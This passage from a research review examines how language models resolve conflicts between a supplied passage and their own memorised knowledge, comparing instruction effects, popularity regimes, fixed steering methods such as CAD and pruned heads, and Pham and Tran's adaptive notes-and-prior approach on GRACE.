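A contradicting passage lowered scores on every task except extraction, whichever source the model was supposed to use. On extraction, Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 when the passage agreed with its memory and 79.5 when it didn't, on a measure that gives partial credit. Like the smaller models, GPT-5.2 did worse when the passage contradicted its memory. Its score on the memory-only task fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and to 71.8% with an implausible one.

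Adding an explanation made models rely more on the passage, which raised the context-only score in four of the five open models and lowered the memory-only score in all five. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15.3 points on the context-only task and lost 21.6 on the memory-only task. If an intervention on heads or features had the same two effects, it would raise a user's average score only if more than 59% of their requests were context-only.

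The explanation result is also more dependable. When Sun and colleagues reworded the context-only instruction for Mistral-7B, the model scored 44.8% with agreeing passages and 57.5% with contradicting ones. This reverses the order in the table, so their conclusion that the relative patterns stayed the same is wrong for this comparison. But the explanation still raised the context-only score to 71.5% and lowered the memory-only score from 15.3% to 7.6%.

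Relying more on context may not always do such harm. The researchers also repeated the contradicting passage until it was as long as the version with an explanation. In the detailed results, repetition improved context-only scores without much extra distraction on the memory-only task, although the abstract lists it among the strategies that harm memory tasks.

On the combined task, a model should favour neither memory nor context. The five open models selected exactly the two correct answers at most 2.1% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted memory, and between 5.7% and 14.3% of the time when the passage was implausible. Strengthening either source helps one answer at the expense of the other, so it can't be expected to solve the task.

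Grading is another task in which a language model must use the right source. It should compare answers with the reference it was given, but it may judge them by what it learned in training instead. In a small test with 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). It marked one answer wrong for recommending motor oil for toothache, although the answer followed the passage and matched the reference. The same error could affect studies that use a model to judge whether a steered answer follows a false document, as Zhang and colleagues did for KPI.

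### What tips the answer when nobody names a source

Most prompts don't specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree about whether models are stubborn because they mixed three situations, which he calls regimes:

1. The model sees one document and answers. The quality of the document should matter most.
2. The model has already stated its own answer when it sees a document that contradicts it. How well it knows the fact should matter most.
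3. The task specifies the source, as in the experiment with two instructions.

He tested the first two by giving the same five models 450 PopQA questions, split into three groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models followed a false sentence in the least and most popular groups.

| Model | Regime 1: obscure | Regime 1: popular | Regime 2: obscure | Regime 2: popular |
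|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The prediction for the second regime held clearly in four models. Gemini's difference was only 1.5 points, and whether it counts as significant depends on how the analysis treats answers that match neither source. In the first regime, popularity made little difference except in Llama. The claim that document quality matters most there remains untested, because every false sentence had the same simple form. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, but its results give 71.0%.)

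The two regimes differ in the prompt as well as in the model's earlier answer. The prompt in the second regime includes a statement that a new source disagrees, which could itself make the model more careful. Showing the same statement to a model that hasn't yet answered would separate its effect from that of the earlier answer.

Popularity is a proxy for what Jeripity Venkata calls strength, which is how often the model saw a fact in training. He distinguishes this from uniqueness, which is how consistent the training data was about the fact. For example, a model may have seen a country's prime minister named thousands of times, but with several different names over the years. He measured uniqueness by how rarely editors had changed the subject's entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts. The two measures were uncorrelated ($r = -0.002$), and only strength predicted resistance to the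 false sentence. This is weak evidence that uniqueness doesn't matter, because the edit count covers the whole entry instead of the fact in question, and some facts, such as the director of a finished film, don't change. He notes that uniqueness may matter more for facts that change.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that frequency affected answers where the framework predicts little effect. Their prompts belong to the first regime because the model reads one false sentence and then answers. In 17 of their 31 models, answers from memory were clearly more common for countries whose names appear more often in text, so Llama's result may be less exceptional than it looks. But frequency had no effect in Qwen3-32B.

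Larger models also gave more memory answers (a rank correlation of 0.53 across all models and kinds of fact), although small models had often not learned the fact. In Pythia-2.8B, moving the false sentence from before a stretch of unrelated prose to just before the question reduced context answers from about 93% to 41%. Changing "is" to "is not" in the sentence lowered the share of context answers by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B, but hardly at all in the smallest Pythia model, which apparently copied the city whatever the sentence claimed about it.

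This variation is a problem for a method with a fixed strength, even if the direction is right. An adjustment just strong enough to restore "Paris" could be too weak for a country that rarely appeared in the training data, and unnecessary when the sentence reads "The capital of France is not Rome".

### The case against fixing the direction in advance

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, object to any method that settles conflicts by a rule chosen before the question arrives. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If a fraction $\pi$ of the contexts are right, a fixed rule $\phi$ has the average score

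$$S_\phi(\pi) = \pi\,S_\phi(1) + (1-\pi)\,S_\phi(0)$$

where $S_\phi(1)$ is its score on right contexts and $S_\phi(0)$ its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line. It assumes that two applications differ only in how often their contexts are right.

GRACE was built to measure the two ends of the line. It asks the same question with different sets of facts from Wikidata, which may give the right answer, a wrong answer, both or neither. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied by 100. Scores for the three mixtures are calculated from those at the two ends. The plain reader is an ordinary prompt that lets the model use either source, and GenRead answers from memory without reading the context.

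| Method | All contexts wrong | 10% right | 50% right | 90% right | All contexts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | −19.1 | −11.6 | 18.3 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| CAD | −45.5 | −34.9 | 7.4 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) beats the plain reader only when more than about 85% of the contexts are right. A model with permanently pruned heads or strengthened neurons also follows a fixed rule, so the same argument should apply to it. But Pham and Tran did not test PH3, IRCAN or SpARE, so we don't know the thresholds for those methods.

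AdaCAD, a variant of CAD, adjusts how strongly it favours context for each prompt. It favours context more when the model's predictions with and without the context differ more, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is symmetric, so it can't show which prediction is right. With wrong contexts, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.345 on questions Llama could answer from memory and 0.343 on those it got wrong. On the 267 questions Llama could answer from memory, Llama without AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time and usually abstained. With AdaCAD, it gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time. The classifiers that detect a conflict in a model's middle layers also can't show which source is right.

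### Notes, a prior and where they fail

The alternative has two parts. First, the model writes down what it knows as short notes, in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reads the context together with the notes and reports what each source supports. Second, a trained selector gives every candidate answer a probability of being correct, and the user supplies $\pi$, the expected share of right contexts. The selector adjusts each answer that came from the context:

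$$\mathrm{logit}\,P'(a) = \mathrm{logit}\,P(a) + \mathrm{logit}\,\pi - \mathrm{logit}\,\pi_0$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}\,p$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and $\pi_0 = 0.25$ is the share of correct contexts in the selector's training data. Suppose the selector gives "Rome", the answer from context, a probability of 0.40 and "Paris", the answer from memory, 0.55 (invented numbers). If a user expects 75% of contexts to be right, the method multiplies the odds of "Rome" by nine, from 2:3 to 6:1, which raises its probability to 0.86. If a user expects 10%, the method divides the original odds by three, which lowers the probability to 0.18. "Paris" stays at 0.55 because the method doesn't adjust answers from memory. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half and otherwise abstains, so the first user gets "Rome" and the second gets "Paris".

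On GRACE, the system scored 35.0 with Llama and 45.3 with a larger Qwen model, compared with 27.5 and 29.4 for the best existing methods. Pham and Tran developed the system on these data, so they treat the scores as an upper bound. They also tested it elsewhere and report several failures:

- **ClashEval**, in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts. With Llama, the system scored −29.1 and GenRead −9.5. The selector had learned from database facts and was badly overconfident about prose: it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.
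- **Questions about housing law.** Qwen got 60% of these wrong from memory, so its notes were of little use. The system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4.
- **Facts that change.** On GRACE questions about owners, chief executives and similar roles, the Qwen system lost 16.1 points when the context was right. The case of Argentina's footballers is of this kind.

The system is also slow. It took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, compared with 0.07 for the plain reader.

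### Where a fixed direction is what the user wants

The argument about straight lines does not rule out fixed directions, because for any known $\pi$, the fixed rule designed for that value achieves the best possible score. In an application that answers questions from a company's handbook, $\pi$ is known to be close to 1, and users want the handbook's answer even where it contradicts what the model learned. Pham and Tran's results support this. When 99% of the contexts were right, their system led the best fixed method by only 0.7 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen, and neither lead was statistically significant.

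An application that serves several tasks can also switch between favouring memory and favouring context. It could prune heads to favour context when the user asks for a summary of a contract, then restore them for a general question. PH3 and SpARE can steer in either direction, but IRCAN steers only towards context.

A plain instruction may do the same job as a fixed intervention, as it did for the frontier models above, although the smaller models' context-only scores leave more room for an intervention to help. Even when the document should override the model's memory, it doesn't always contain the answer. A constant push towards context can then hurt performance, as PH3's losses on irrelevant text in *CUB* show.

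### What an adaptive method would have to detect

A method that chose the direction for each prompt would need at least four pieces of information: whether the instruction calls for memory, context or both, whether the context is relevant to the question, how reliably the model knows the fact, and how far to trust the document. The first three might be detectable in the model's internal vectors. The fourth depends partly on where the document came from, which may not be clear from either the prompt or the vectors, so Pham and Tran ask the user for it.

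None of these four studies links the choice of source to specific heads, neurons or features. Two measure only outputs. Fouilhé and colleagues examined the layers where the two answers separate, but not what determines which one the model gives. Pham and Tran added one of the model's internal vectors to the network that rates the notes, but this made no useful difference. Their test is narrow because it concerns whether a note is true and doesn't locate any component.

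Minder and colleagues' direction is the nearest candidate, at least for the first piece of information, since they found it by contrasting instructions that named different sources. A prompt's position along that direction could determine which of PH3's two sets of heads to prune. Testing this on Sun and colleagues' context-only and memory-only tasks, with the same facts in both, would show whether choosing the heads this way beats either fixed setting. The combined task would be harder, because no single position between "memory" and "context" obviously corresponds to "give both".
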